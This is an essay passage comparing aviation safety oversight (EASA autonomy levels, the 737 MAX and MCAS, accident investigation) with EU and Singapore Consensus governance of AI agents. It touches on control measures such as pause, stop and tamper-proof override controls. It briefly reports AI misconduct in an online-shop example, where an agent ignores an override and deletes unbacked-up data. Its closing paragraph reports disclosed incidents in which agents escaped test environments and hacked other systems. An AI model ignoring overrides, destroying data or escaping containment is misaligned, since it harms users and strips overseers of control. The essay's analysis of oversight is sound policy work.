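EASA is preparing for more autonomy than the pilots' associations would accept. It distinguishes four levels of AI. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions; at level 1, it assists people; at level 2, it acts under their oversight; and at level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. In October 2024, EASA did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. But in June 2026 it published draft guidance that covers level 3, where the human user may be remote or not present at all (*EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*, 2026).

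EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask how a system handles alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS would have been hard to defend on that last point. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to aviation. Neither the specifications nor the June guidance is final.

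The 2026 Singapore Consensus takes a similar approach to agents in general. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to prepare this statement of research priorities. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including one on human oversight. Because people cannot approve every action in a long task, they should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Developers can relax the approvals once an agent has proved reliable.

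Two other principles in the companion report correspond to showing and overriding. The first is that people should be able to understand an agent's plans and choices of tools. The second is that they should be able to pause, redirect and stop the agent, and reverse its actions, using controls it cannot tamper with. None of this is legally binding, but developers and researchers from countries that compete over AI contributed to it.

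The idea of earning autonomy is sensible but hard to apply when failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 actions without a serious error. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, because

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05,

which means an agent with that error rate would have a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. If it takes 1,000 actions a day, it could make three serious errors a day. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed an error, and that the developer has not changed the model since.

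### Dividing the responsibility

The Singapore Consensus divides the work according to what each party controls. Developers build the stop controls, deployers decide when people must step in, and whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. This is also a good starting point for assigning blame, because it holds people responsible for things they could have changed.

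In the example of the online shop, the developer should be responsible for an agent that ignores an override, and the shop for giving the agent permission to delete data that nobody had backed up. The engineer should be responsible for giving a careless instruction, but not for missing a danger that the screen did not show.

Baum and colleagues would hold the person who sets an agent to work answerable even without fault, because that person had a chance to take precautions. Being answerable here means having to explain and respond, which is less than being blamed. This seems fair for a company that chose the agent and its permissions. But an employee who had to use the agent could become another moral crumple zone, held responsible for a system they had little control over.

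The AI Act can also shift responsibility to a company that adapts an existing system. If a recruitment firm makes a general-purpose agent high-risk by adapting it to screen job applicants, the firm takes on the duties of a provider.

An EU code of practice calls for four roles within the companies that develop the most capable models: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that people in these roles need money, staff, information and computing power. Critics make the same demand for supervisors, but here it applies to executives and risk managers.

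### How aviation enforces its principles

Aviation has better principles on paper than most industries, but it also has several ways to find out whether companies follow them.

| | Airliners | AI agents in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The regulator approves the design and major changes to it | Providers will assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves; other agents need no such assessment |
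| Incident reports | Airlines, manufacturers and crews must report many kinds of safety event, including some that harmed nobody | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents; providers of high-risk systems will have similar duties |
| Investigation | An independent body looks for causes in order to prevent another accident | Regulators can investigate breaches, but there is no dedicated accident investigator |
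| Power to act | The regulator can ground a fleet | Authorities can restrict or withdraw some systems and models |

Regulatory approval did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, because the regulators had incomplete information about MCAS. Investigations also have weaknesses. IFALPA warned in April 2026 that late, incomplete or unpublished accident reports deprive the industry of safety information. But after the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could recover flight recorders, compare the two accidents with an earlier flight that landed safely, and publish findings that Boeing did not control.

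An investigator would need similar evidence about an agent. ECA and IFALPA want to be able to reconstruct exactly what an AI system showed a person at a given time. For an agent, that would mean saving a record of the approval screen as well as the command. Reports of near misses, such as a deletion that a user stopped in time, would also help because they reveal hazards before anyone suffers a loss. Researchers who want to count such failures must now rely largely on public incident records and Reddit complaints.

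European enforcement has begun with the developers of general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed the incidents, in which agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Unlike an airliner crash, an agent's failure inside a company may not become public unless someone reports it.
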